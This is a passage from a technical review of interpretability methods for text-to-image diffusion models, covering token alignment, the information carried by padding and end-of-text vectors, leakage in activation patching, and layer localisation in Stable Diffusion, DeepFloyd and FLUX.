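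A good template reduces the problem before any filtering. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full alignment, where every example has the same structure and length, from partial alignment, where only certain important tokens correspond. "A house in the style of Van Gogh" allows partial alignment because the name comes last, so replacing it with "Monet" shifts only the end-of-text token and the padding.

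The experimenter can also add filler words. If "Monet" takes one token and "Van Gogh" two, "A house in the style of painter Monet" has the same length as the original. The filler should come before the name, so that "Monet" lines up with "Gogh", the last token of the original subject. However, "painter" is then part of the difference between the two prompts, and it may make the image more painterly. A filler with less visual meaning would be better, but even a neutral word can change the encoded vectors of the tokens after it.

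Extra words also compete for attention. In *Conditioning Matters*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) added detailed descriptions to prompts for editing images with FLUX. The details helped to preserve the background, but in one example they left the requested sushi no longer clearly recognisable. The researchers attribute this to attention weights, which add up to a fixed total across tokens. One filler word should have a much smaller effect than a long description, but adding the same filler to both prompts, where possible, would keep this effect out of the comparison.

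### Mapping spans by word

An experimenter can also leave the prompts unchanged and record which of their tokens correspond. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to edit images. The method generates an image from each of two prompts with the same random seed and copies cross-attention maps from the original run into the edited one. Each map contains one token's attention weight at each image position.

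An alignment function $A$ takes the position $j$ of a token in the new prompt and returns the position of the matching token in the original, or "None" if there is no match. For image position $i$, the edited map is

$$\hat M_{i,j} = \begin{cases} M^*_{i,j} & \text{if } A(j) = \text{None} \\ M_{i,A(j)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ holds the maps of the original prompt and $M^*$ those of the new one. In the dog and pelican example, $A(5)=3$ for "near", $A(6)=4$ for "the" and $A(7)=5$ for "house". The three fragments of "pelican" have no exact match.

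Zhan and colleagues find the matches automatically with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that occurs in both prompts in the same order. Their algorithm fills a table in which $L_{i,j}$ is the length of the best match between the first $i$ tokens of one prompt and the first $j$ tokens of the other:

$$L_{i,j} = \begin{cases} L_{i-1,j-1} + 1 & \text{if the two tokens are the same} \\ \max(L_{i-1,j},\, L_{i,j-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

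The table starts with zeros along its edges. Tracing back from the last cell gives the matching positions. In the example, these are the positions of "The", "near", "the" and "house". Because the method compares tokens, not meanings, it can match a word fragment that occurs in two unrelated words.

The subject itself needs another rule. When two words have different numbers of tokens, Hertz and colleagues duplicate or average their attention maps. Applying the same idea to text vectors has side effects. If the experimenter copies the "dog" vector into all three positions of "pelican", cross-attention meets the same key three times. Suppose an image position would give a single copy a share $p$ of its attention. Three identical copies then receive a total of

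$$\frac{3p}{1+2p}$$

so a share of 0.20 grows to 0.43. In the opposite direction, averaging "pe", "lic" and "an" into one vector leaves only a third of "lic". A cleaner alternative would be to copy "dog" into one position and fill the other two with clean pads. For a pelican that has to fit into one position, the experimenter could copy only "lic". These calculations and alternatives follow from how attention works and do not come from the published studies.

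Even a correctly matched word can have different vectors in two prompts, because its vector also depends on its position and context. Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that a vector can still work when moved to a new position and context. They collected 110 prompts in which a model misread an ambiguous word, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", for which it drew baseball bats. They encoded the word and its immediate modifiers separately, as in "bats fly", and put the resulting vectors into the full prompt. The share of misread prompts fell from 94 to 14 per cent in FLUX-schnell and from 79 to 20 per cent in FLUX-dev.

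They also replaced the vector for "runway" in "a businesswoman on a runway" with its vector from a prompt containing only that word. The image changed from a fashion runway to an airport runway, even though the vector had moved from the start of one sequence to the end of another. These results support mapping by word in models that use T5. They do not show what happens when the two subjects have different lengths, because both sets of vectors came from the same words.

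Misalignment can also affect images when both prompts mean the same thing. Zhan and colleagues started with aligned prompt pairs for FLUX and rearranged them slightly or strongly while preserving their meaning. Better alignment reduced the distance between the two runs' attention maps and preserved more of the background. Part of the difference between the maps may come from comparing different words, but the effect on the background shows that rearranging the prompts also changed the image.

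Averaging results over many captions raises a different alignment problem. One caption may have "dog" as its subject and another "pelican", so "position 3" means something different in each. In language models, Haklay and colleagues handle this by labelling spans and treating each span as one position. For example, they label both "war" and "Black Plague" as "Subject" and sum the effects within each span. This makes results comparable across captions, but it does not align the clean and corrupted versions of a single caption.

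Adding up effects can also hide them if positive and negative ones cancel out. In GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues compared two rankings of connections between the model's components, one of which allowed effects at different positions to cancel out. The top 1 per cent of connections differed by 17.1 per cent between the two rankings, compared with 3.9 per cent between different subsets of the data ranked by the same method. An image experiment should therefore keep the scores for individual tokens as well as the total for the span.

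### Patching only the last subject token

An experimenter can avoid matching one token with three by patching only the last token of each subject. The 2023 study found the causal state at this position in Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

Kaplan and colleagues (ACL 2026) tested which tokens convey an item. They call a token representative if the image generated from its vector, with clean pads in all the other positions, shows the whole item. The data contained 3,891 distinct nouns, proper nouns and adjectives. A vision-language model checked the images and was 92.7 per cent accurate on a small sample that people had also judged.

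| Image generator | Text encoder | Attention | Items without a representative token | Usual position of the representative token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-schnell | T5 | Both directions | 11% | Varies |
| SDXL-Turbo | CLIP | Earlier tokens only | 55% | Last |
| SANA | Gemma | Earlier tokens only | Less than 11% | Last |

The last-token rule works best for Gemma and is unreliable for T5. In FLUX, the representative token is "lic" in the middle of "pelican" and "T" at the start of "T-shirt". In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough to convey the whole expression, although "Bridge" comes last. Copying "dog" over only the last fragment of "pelican" leaves "lic" in the prompt, and "lic" may still produce the bird.

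Kaplan and colleagues could not find a simple rule for which tokens are representative in T5. Whether a token was representative correlated moderately with how closely its spelling matched the full item ($r \approx -0.4$ for edit distance) and weakly with how often the two occurred together in training text ($r \approx 0.15$). However, a single linear layer applied to the encoded vectors predicted with 83 per cent accuracy which tokens were redundant. An experimenter could use this kind of classifier to choose a token for patching without first generating an image from each one.

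For CLIP, the last token is usually the right choice when a representative token exists, but more than half of the items have no such token. Kaplan and colleagues think their method works less well on CLIP because it also replaces the end-of-text token, which contains much of the prompt's meaning. Restoring the last subject token at the encoder's output may therefore have little effect. Restoring it in an early encoder layer can have a larger effect, as it did in the 2023 tracing.

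The test also measures what the image generator can draw, which may be less than what the encoder represents. In FLUX-schnell, items with no representative token were missing from the full-prompt image in 88 per cent of cases. Kaplan and colleagues decoded T5's vectors for these missing items into text and got an accurate description for 67 per cent of them. The vectors for "tuba", for example, yielded a description of a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece. A failed image is therefore weak evidence that a token contains no information about the subject.

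If the experimenter restores only one token, they should put clean pads in the other positions of the corrupted subject so that no fragments remain. Clean pads inside a prompt seem to do little harm. When Kaplan and colleagues used them to replace all the non-representative tokens in FLUX-schnell, 98.9 per cent of the prompts that had produced a matching image still did so.

### Swapping the whole text sequence

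An experiment that only tests which layers use the text does not need to match individual words between prompts. LocoGen gives the selected layers the complete embedding of another prompt, including its end-of-text and padding vectors. Both sequences have the same padded length, so "dog" can replace "pelican" without any mapping between their tokens, and no vectors from the old sequence remain in those layers. The keyword swaps by Staniszewski and colleagues also did not require equal token counts.

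If a model masks padding, the experimenter has to replace the mask along with the sequence. Otherwise, a mask made for "The dog near the house" would hide "house" and the end-of-sequence token in the longer pelican prompt.

The main drawback of a whole-sequence swap is that it cannot show which token carried the information. A layer might respond to the subject itself, to another word whose vector changed with it, or to the end-of-text token. To find out, an experimenter could first identify the relevant layers with whole-sequence swaps on all the prompts, then patch individual tokens in those layers using only pairs of equal length. The equal-length requirement would reduce the number of subjects in the second experiment but not in the search for layers.

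## What padding and end-of-text tokens carry out of the text encoder

A whole-sequence swap replaces every vector in the text embedding, but many experiments change only the vectors for the subject. The end-of-text and padding vectors may then still carry information about the subject. How much this matters depends on what the encoder puts into those vectors and whether the image generator uses it.

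### How the prompt reaches the padding

CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Yu and colleagues point out that the encoder has no padding mask, which would hide the padding tokens. Because padding follows the prompt, each padding position can attend to the whole prompt, and its encoded vector depends on the prompt's words even though the padding token has no meaning of its own.

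The T5 encoder has no causal mask, so without a padding mask, the word vectors and padding vectors depend on each other. A padding mask usually stops other positions from attending to the padding but still lets the padding positions attend to the words. The padding positions' output vectors therefore still depend on the prompt, and the image generator can use them unless it has its own mask. This follows from how attention masks work and is not a published result.

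The studies discussed here do not report T5's mask setting in DeepFloyd, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, and two implementations of the same model could use different settings. An experimenter can check the setting by encoding the same prompt with two amounts of padding. If the vectors for the words change by more than rounding error, T5 is attending to the padding. This check doesn't work for CLIP because words there can never attend to the padding that follows them.

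### Which token fills the unused positions

CLIP-based models also differ in their padding token. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion v1.4 pads by repeating the end-of-text token. The house prompt therefore ends with 68 copies of that token. All of them can attend to the full prompt, and the encoder turns them into nearly identical vectors.

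Stable Diffusion v2.1 uses OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, and Kim and No report that it pads with a neutral token instead. Not all software does this. In *Correrct Transformers Pad Token*, a correction submitted to the model-hosting site Hugging Face, patrickvonplaten showed that OpenCLIP's own tokenizer pads with token 0, an exclamation mark, while the Hugging Face copy used the end-of-text token. A reply warned that other copies probably had the same error. At least one tokenizer configuration derived from v2.1 still lists the end-of-text token as padding.

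Stable Diffusion XL has two tokenizers with different padding tokens, as a user reported on the same site (Clement, in *different pad tokens across tokenizers results in errors*). Its two encoders can therefore receive the same tokens for the words of a prompt but different tokens after them.

| Model | Encoder of the text sequence | Padding token | Can words attend to padding? |
|---|---|---|---|
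| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | CLIP | End-of-text token | No |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | OpenCLIP | Neutral token, though copies vary | No |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP and OpenCLIP | Different for each encoder | No |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Set separately for each encoder | Only in T5, if nothing masks it |
| FLUX, DeepFloyd | T5 | T5's padding token | If nothing masks it |

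Because of these differences, an experimenter should print the token IDs that the pipeline sends to each encoder rather than infer them from the model's name.

### Generating images from the padding alone

The most direct test of what padding contributes is to generate an image from the padding vectors without the words. *Padding Tone* does this by encoding two sequences with the text encoder $\mathcal{T}$. One holds the $k$ prompt tokens followed by padding, and the other holds only padding:

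$$E_{\text{full}} = \mathcal{T}([P_1, \dots, P_k, \text{pad}, \dots, \text{pad}]), \qquad E_{\text{clean}} = \mathcal{T}([\text{pad}, \dots, \text{pad}])$$

Both have length $N$. The experiment then combines parts of the two encoded sequences:

$$E_{\text{prompt}} = \big[E_{\text{full}}^{0:k},\; E_{\text{clean}}^{k+1:N-1}\big], \qquad E_{\text{pads}} = \big[E_{\text{clean}}^{0:k},\; E_{\text{full}}^{k+1:N-1}\big]$$

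The superscripts give the range of positions. $E_{\text{prompt}}$ keeps the encoded words and replaces the padding with clean pads. $E_{\text{pads}}$ keeps the padding and replaces the encoded words with clean pads, so anything from the prompt that appears in the image must have come through the padding vectors.

The test covered six models. Stable Diffusion 2, 3 and XL and FLUX-schnell use text encoders that stayed frozen while the image generator was trained. The other two use encoders that were trained on the image task. LDM, an early latent diffusion model, uses a BERT encoder trained together with the image generator, and LLaMA-UNet uses the language model LLaMA, adapted with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices.

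The researchers used GPT-4o to write 500 new prompts in the style of an existing benchmark, to avoid prompts that the models might have seen in training. They generated images from each prompt with ten seeds, which gave 5,000 images for every model and type of text embedding. Images generated from clean pads alone served as a lower bound.

In the four models with frozen encoders, replacing the padding with clean pads hardly changed the CLIP score. Images generated from the padding alone scored almost as low as images from clean pads. In LDM and LLaMA-UNet, images generated from the padding alone matched the prompt well, and in LLaMA-UNet they matched it better than images generated from the words alone.

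*Padding Tone* also measures kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the visual features of two sets of images. The reference set is the images from the full text embedding, and a lower KID means a closer match. The paper gives no values for Stable Diffusion XL.

| Model | KID, words only | KID, padding only |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.01 | 15.74 |
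| LDM | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | 7.37 | 0.48 |

Of the two adapted models, LDM still produces images closer to the normal ones from the words alone than from the padding, while LLaMA-UNet produces much closer images from the padding. KID compares whole sets of images, so it would not detect a model that drew the right kinds of picture for the wrong prompts, but the CLIP scores rule out such a mismatch.

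Padding closest to the prompt carries the most information about it. The researchers divided LLaMA-UNet's padding into five equal segments and generated images from one segment at a time. Images from the first segment scored 0.30 against the prompt, those from the second 0.23 and those from the third 0.17. The researchers suggest that causal masking or positional encoding may explain the decline. Causal masking alone does not seem sufficient, because later padding tokens can attend to every word that earlier ones can.

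*Padding Tone* concludes that encoders learn to use padding when they are trained for image generation. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this, since LDM and LLaMA-UNet also differ from the others in their encoders and training data. A test within LLaMA-UNet is more convincing. Scaling down the LoRA matrices reduced the number of padding positions that contributed to the image, so the adaptation itself seems to have caused the encoder to use more of them.

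### How much the end-of-text token holds

CLIP's training compares the encoded end-of-text vector with the image, so this vector has to summarise the whole prompt. In another test, *Padding Tone* kept only that vector and replaced all other positions with clean pads.

| Model | CLIP score, full text embedding | CLIP score, end-of-text vector only |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.34 | 0.30 |
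| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The paper does not report the score for clean pads in these two models. If it were 0.10, as in FLUX-schnell, the end-of-text vector would recover 83 per cent of the prompt's effect in Stable Diffusion XL and 91 per cent in Stable Diffusion 2. These figures may be too high, though, because a CLIP model scores the images, and CLIP was trained to match the end-of-text vector with images. Details that CLIP represents poorly, such as the number of objects, could disappear without lowering the score much.

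The formulas for the padding test do not show whether CLIP's end-of-text token was grouped with the words or with the padding. Given these results, it must have been grouped with the words, because otherwise the padding-only images from Stable Diffusion 2 would have matched their prompts almost as well as normal images did.

The end-of-text results also suggest that the missing start token alone does not explain why the padding-only images failed. As described, the end-of-text test replaces the start token too, and its images still match the prompt.

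### Padding in Stable Diffusion v1.4

Yu and colleagues got a different result from their masking tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4. If each word in their prompt "A photo of dog" is one token, the words occupy positions 1 to 4 and the end-of-text token occupies position 5.

| Masked positions | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Start token and all the padding | A dog |
| 1–11 | Start token and the later padding | No dog |
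| 40–76 | Words, end-of-text token and nearby padding | A dog |

The padding was enough to produce a dog, but only when the first six padding vectors were included. Yu and colleagues conclude that padding matters less the further it is from the words. They also replaced the padding vectors of "A waterfall between the mountains" with those of a style description, such as one for a cartoon. The waterfall kept its composition and took on the new style. They suggest that the words' vectors mainly represent content and the padding vectors mainly style. The evidence is a few example images, without scores.

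Kim and No ran a larger test on the same model with 458 memorised prompts, which are prompts for which the model reproduces a training image almost exactly. They used SSCD, a copy-detection score, to measure how closely each altered image resembled the original, and treated values near 0.5 as a close resemblance.

| Change to the text embedding | Similarity to original image | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
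| Words set to zero | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| End-of-text vector set to zero | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Words and end-of-text vector replaced with the average padding vector | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Removing the end-of-text vector changed almost nothing, because the padding holds dozens of near-copies of it. Removing the padding produced a completely different picture. Kim and No conclude that padding plays a dominant role in both memorisation and image quality, but the CLIP scores support the narrower claim that padding determined which picture appeared more than whether it fitted the prompt. Images generated without the padding matched their prompts as well as images generated without the words.

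Ordinary prompts seem to depend less on padding. Across 1,500 prompts that the model had not memorised, changing the padding token to an exclamation mark left the average CLIP score at 0.35, and setting 70 per cent of the padding vectors to zero lowered it only to 0.34. These results don't show that the padding is empty, because the words may be enough without it.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from treating "the padding contains the prompt" and "the image generator uses the padding" as the same claim. Yu and colleagues' argument about masks supports the first claim, because CLIP computes its padding vectors from the words. The experiment in *Padding Tone* tests the second. *Padding Tone* concludes from the poor padding-only images that frozen encoders do not put meaningful information into padding, but the vectors could hold information that the image generator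 ignores. An experimenter could test for content directly by training a simple classifier to identify the subject from the padding vectors.

In FLUX, the text encoder puts little of the prompt into the padding, but *ASemConsist* (2025) reports that writing additional meaning into the padding vectors affects the image. The image generator can also write information into the padding during denoising. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) finds that padding holds the colour and style of a reference image.

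Model version explains this disagreement better than the distinction between what the padding contains and what the image generator uses, because Yu and colleagues' dog example also shows that the generator uses the padding. Kim and No dispute *Padding Tone* by name, but they tested Stable Diffusion v1.4, while *Padding Tone*'s Stable Diffusion results come from versions 2, 3 and XL. Both sets of results can be correct, but the claim that models with frozen encoders ignore padding is then too general.

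Kim and No attribute the fact that v2.1 reproduces training images much less often than v1.4 to the padding token. In v1.4, each padding vector is nearly a copy of the vector that summarises the prompt, while v2.1 pads with a different token. However, v2.1 also has a different encoder and training data. Changing the padding token within v1.4 is a better test, and for memorised prompts it lowered the similarity to the original image to 0.14 while the CLIP score stayed at 0.32. Kim and No do not report images generated from the new padding alone, which a direct comparison with *Padding Tone* would require.

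Evidence from later models fits this explanation less well. *ASemConsist* reports that in Stable Diffusion 3.5, OpenCLIP's padding keeps substantial content from the prompt, while CLIP's and T5's mostly does not. If CLIP's tokenizer pads with the end-of-text token and OpenCLIP's does not, this explanation predicts that CLIP's padding would keep more of the prompt than OpenCLIP's. The encoder, and what the image generator learned to do with its output, must also matter.

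Copies of the end-of-text token do not stay identical in the text encoder. *STEDiff* (2026) measured the similarity between the first end-of-text vector and the padded ones after it, and found that it fell with distance, much more sharply for complex prompts than for simple ones. Distant padding may therefore carry less information about a long prompt than about "A photo of dog".

### What remains after corrupting only the subject's vectors

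*Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024), which mainly used Stable Diffusion v1.4, gives the clearest example of leakage. The model tends to draw glasses for the prompt "a man without glasses". Zeroing the encoded vector for "glasses" did not remove them, and neither did zeroing all the end-of-text and padding vectors. The glasses disappeared only when the researchers did both, which often changed other parts of the image too.

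This is the OR case that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, in which either of two components is enough to maintain the behaviour. However, the model often adds glasses when the prompt is just "a man", so some of the remaining glasses may come from the model's default picture of a man rather than from leaked text.

The same problem affects the house prompt. Suppose an experimenter encodes it and then replaces only the two vectors for "Van Gogh" with noise or with the vectors for another two-token name.

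| Positions | Tokens | After corrupting only the name's encoded vectors | After encoding a prompt with another two-token name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Start token, "A house in the style of" | Unchanged, never contained the name | Unchanged |
| 7–8 | "Van Gogh" | Corrupted | New name |
| 9 | End-of-text token | Still computed from "Van Gogh" | Computed from the new name |
| 10–76 | Padding | Still computed from "Van Gogh" | Computed from the new name |

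Many small contributions from the padding can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that one image position gives the name 10 per cent of its attention, the end-of-text vector 5 per cent and each padding vector 0.4 per cent. The 68 vectors after the name then together receive 31.8 per cent, more than three times the name's share. In v1.4 these vectors are so similar that their effects would largely reinforce one another.

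A simple score can measure the leak. Let $S_{\text{span}}$ be the score against "Van Gogh" after corrupting only the name's vectors, and $S_{\text{whole}}$ the score after encoding the changed prompt in full. The share of the effect that survives is

$$L = \frac{S_{\text{span}} - S_{\text{whole}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{whole}}}$$

In an invented example, the span-only, whole-prompt and clean images score 0.27, 0.20 and 0.30, so $L$ is 0.7. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is then only 0.03 in the span-only experiment, so a chance change of 0.01 in the restored score moves the recovery by 0.33, compared with 0.10 in the whole-prompt experiment. $L$ is a suggested measure, not an established metric.

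The leak can also hide relevant layers. A cross-attention layer that takes the style mainly from the end-of-text vector receives almost the same useful text in both runs, so restoring it changes little even though the layer helps produce the Van Gogh style. The trace will be biased towards layers that use the name's own vectors. Basu and colleagues' wording in 2023 leaves open whether they added their noise after the encoder. If they did, this bias could have affected their UNet results as well.

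After a swap, the corrupted image can look right even though the padding still leaks information about the original word. Yu and colleagues replaced only the encoded vector for "dog" with the one for "cat", left the padding alone and got a cat. The new word apparently outweighed what the padding still held about the dog. Zeroing the vector for "glasses", by contrast, left nothing to compete with the padding. An experimenter who swaps a single vector could check for a leak by setting the new vector to zero. If the original object reappears, the corrupted run still contained information about it.

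The simplest remedy is to change the prompt before encoding it, so that the end-of-text and padding vectors change along with the name. This matters even more for T5, because the vectors for words before the name can also contain information about it. If the change has to come after the encoder, the experimenter can take all the affected vectors from the encoded replacement prompt. Using clean pads at those positions would also remove Van Gogh, but it would discard any information about the house in the end-of-text and padding vectors.

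Removing just the subject from the later vectors is difficult. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues found that the end-of-text and padding vectors repeat much of the same information. In a sample of 100 images, they could rebuild these vectors from about eight directions on average with almost no visible change. They therefore combined them with the vector for the unwanted word into one matrix, and shrank its strongest directions by replacing each singular value $\sigma$ with

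$$\hat\sigma = \sigma e^{-\sigma}$$

A singular value measures how much of the matrix lies along one direction. The method shrinks large values much more than small ones, so a value of 5 falls to about 0.03, while a value of 0.1 falls only to 0.09. On 100 captions from MS-COCO, this shrinking reduced the detection score for the unwanted object from 0.451 to 0.367. Also optimising the text embedding during denoising lowered the score to 0.132. The strongest directions probably also contain other parts of the prompt, so this method corrupts the prompt less precisely than encoding a changed prompt does.

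### Why last-token edits failed in DeepFloyd

Basu and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2024 when they tried to remove styles from DeepFloyd permanently. Their editing method, LocoEdit, changes the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers that LocoGen selects. It uses only the encoded vector of the last subject token, such as "Gogh", and changes each matrix so that this vector has the effect that the last token of a neutral prompt had before. For one matrix, the method minimises

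$$\|X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} W_0\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W_0\|^2$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $W$ the edited one, and the rows of $X_{\text{orig}}$ and $X_{\text{target}}$ are the last-token vectors from the original and neutral prompts. The second term keeps the edit small, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

The edits worked in the Stable Diffusion models, which use CLIP, but not in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Basu and colleagues explain that tokens after the last subject token in T5 also carry essential information about the attribute, so changing the effect of one vector is not enough.

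That explanation seems incomplete, because the end-of-text and padding vectors in CLIP also come after the subject and contain information about it. The formula suggests why the edit could still work there. For a single pair of row vectors $x$ and $y$, the original and the target, the edited matrix changes the output for any other text vector $v$ by

$$v(W - W_0) = \frac{v \cdot x}{\|x\|^2 + \lambda}\,(y - x)\,W_0$$

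The edit also affects other positions, in proportion to how much their vectors overlap with the vector for "Gogh". If CLIP's end-of-text and padding vectors overlap with it strongly, one edit changes the effect of them all. If T5 spreads the style over vectors that point in different directions, most of them keep their old effect. This follows from the editing formula, but Basu and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

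T5's two-way attention may also contribute, because it lets the painter's name influence the vectors for "house" and "style". The last token may also be the wrong one to edit. Kaplan and colleagues found that a word's meaning is often concentrated in one or two dominant tokens, and if the last token is not one of them, editing it would leave the main source of the attribute unchanged.

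## Text tokens that change during denoising

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, which updates the text vectors in each layer. A corrupted prompt therefore sets only the initial values of these vectors, whereas in Stable Diffusion XL it gives every layer the same fixed text input. In later layers, the text vectors also depend on the earlier layers and on the partly denoised image.

### How the text changes from layer to layer

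*Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports 24 transformer blocks in Stable Diffusion 3, 38 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 57 in FLUX.1. In both Stable Diffusion models and the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1, text and image positions have separate weights but share one attention operation. The other 38 FLUX.1 blocks use the same weights for both.

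Leaving out normalisation, a cross-attention layer $l$ computes its text keys and values from the fixed text embedding $e$:

$$K^{(l)} = e\,W_K^{(l)}, \qquad V^{(l)} = e\,W_V^{(l)}$$

In joint attention, $e$ becomes $e_t^{(l)}$, the text vectors that reach layer $l$ at step $t$:

$$K_t^{(l)} = e_t^{(l)}\,W_K^{(l)}, \qquad V_t^{(l)} = e_t^{(l)}\,W_V^{(l)}$$

According to *Padding Tone*, each denoising step starts again from the encoder's output, so the rewritten vectors do not pass directly to the next step. They can still affect that step through the latent.

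Text tokens that change during denoising give a restored run an extra route for information. Suppose the corrupted prompt no longer mentions a dog, and the experimenter restores the image vectors in an early block. Text positions in the next block can take in information about the dog from those vectors and pass it to later blocks, so the restoration may succeed partly because of the text positions. This follows from the architecture and is not a published result.

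### Injection and patching

Zaleska and colleagues call prompt injection the most common way to localize knowledge in image generators. Staniszewski and colleagues used prompt injection to find the layers that determine lettering in Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF. To change the word on a sign from "spring" to "summer", the experimenter encodes both prompts and generates an image from the "spring" prompt, but gives the chosen layer the "summer" encoding at every step, as in LocoGen.

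For Stable Diffusion 3, they used patching.

1. Generate an image from the "summer" prompt, and save the text keys and values of each layer at each step.
2. Generate an image from the "spring" prompt.
3. At every step, overwrite the chosen layer's text keys and values with those saved from the same layer and step.
4. Check which word appears, then repeat from step 2 with the next layer.

In Stable Diffusion XL, the two methods give the same result, because the text keys and values depend only on the encoder output and the layer's weights. Injection takes less compute because it doesn't require a complete run of the "summer" prompt. DeepFloyd IF adds image information to its keys and values, but the text part of these still comes from the fixed encoder output, so injection works there too.

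In Stable Diffusion 3, a middle layer normally receives text tokens that earlier layers have already processed. If the experimenter injects raw encoder output instead, the layer gets an input it never receives in ordinary use, and a failed image may show only that the layer stopped working. Patching avoids this problem by supplying keys and values that the same layer computed in a normal run. These keys and values also depend on the latent, so both runs should start from the same noise.

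The experimenter must overwrite only the text part of the keys and values, because overwriting the image part also copies the original picture. In Staniszewski and colleagues' tests of Prompt-to-Prompt editing on Stable Diffusion 3, overwriting all the keys and values produced images very similar to the originals (a structural similarity of 0.82), but the lettering of the new word scored only 0.31. Overwriting only the text part of the keys raised the lettering score to 0.90 and lowered the similarity to 0.58.

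Selecting the text tokens requires knowing where they are in the sequence. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FLUX.1 places text before the image, while Z-Image, another open generator, places the image first. Code that patches the first 512 positions would change the text in FLUX.1 but part of the image in Z-Image.

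Even when only the text keys and values are patched, the effect spreads further in joint attention than in cross-attention. Text positions also attend to the patched keys and values, so the text vectors passed to later layers can carry some information about "summer". The saved values may also contain information about the "summer" image. Overwriting the text vectors after the patched layer with those from an ordinary "spring" run could limit the spread, but this is a suggestion, not an established procedure.

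The step at which patching starts also matters. Staniszewski and colleagues found that starting slightly later preserved more of the original image, and they report that it also improved the lettering. But in their tests on Stable Diffusion 3, skipping the first two of 28 steps lowered the lettering score from 0.68 to 0.53 on simple signs and raised it only from 0.39 to 0.41 on more varied scenes. A trace that leaves out the earliest steps could therefore underestimate a layer's effect.

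Neither method changes the pooled embedding, which can affect styles and objects. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) suppresses styles and objects by changing the text where it enters the network. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the method had to change both the main text sequence and the layer that processes the pooled embedding.

### Neutral prompts in selected blocks

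In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) replaced the text in several blocks at once. They paired prompts such as "the Batman walking through a desert" with neutral versions such as "a character walking through a desert". Their dataset covers 1,279 targets in six categories.

| Category | Neutral term | Targets | Prompts per target for finding blocks | Prompts per target for evaluation |
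|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | a painting | 1,108 | 20 | 30 |
| Copyrighted characters | a character | 31 | 20 | 30 |
| Unsafe content | a person | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Celebrities | a person | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Landmarks | a place | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Animals | an animal | 40 | 20 | 30 |

They tested FLUX, which uses joint attention, and PixArt-α and SANA, which use cross-attention. Instead of trying every group of blocks, they first ranked the blocks by how much the target's tokens contributed to the image vectors in ordinary runs. For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

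$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\|_2$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. This measures the size of what the token adds to the image position, whereas an attention weight alone would ignore the size of the value vector. Zarei and colleagues averaged the contributions over image positions, prompts and seeds, and selected the $K$ highest-ranked blocks.

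They then tested those blocks with the neutral prompt. In PixArt-α and SANA, they swapped the text input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they ran both prompts and replaced the text input of those blocks in the original run with the corresponding input from the neutral run.

In FLUX, changing two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, while animals depended on more blocks. In PixArt-α, changing four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80 per cent of artists, but removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12.

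Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with an exhaustive search in PixArt-α. The search covered all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks, including those that wrapped around from the last block to the first.

| Method, six blocks | Fall in CLIP score | Fall in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Ranking by contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

Although the ranking could combine blocks that are far apart, the set it found achieved about 85 per cent of the best window's effect. Zarei and colleagues report that the ranking was about 28 times faster. A token's contribution is therefore a useful guide to which blocks matter, but it does not replace intervening in them.

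The FLUX result is harder to interpret than the PixArt-α result. Each FLUX block adds its output to the text vectors it receives, so an overwritten text input normally carries through to later blocks. The paper does not describe restoring the original text after each selected block. Without that step, replacing "the Batman" in one early block can remove him from the text vectors in all later blocks. Replacing the name in two blocks might then be enough because of their position, even if other blocks also use it.

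The same problem may explain a result in *TexTailor*, which disables the text condition by setting the text vectors to zero in one block at a time. Zeroing the vectors disrupted images more than removing the whole block did. The prompt can pass unchanged to the next block when one is removed, but zeroing the vectors may erase it for the rest of the network. Both explanations are inferences from the architecture.

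### Clean pads before every attention block

*Padding Tone* also intervenes inside the denoising network. In its encoder-stage test, FLUX's padding vectors alone were not enough to produce the prompt's content. Those vectors could still gain content during denoising, so a second experiment repeats the replacement in every layer.

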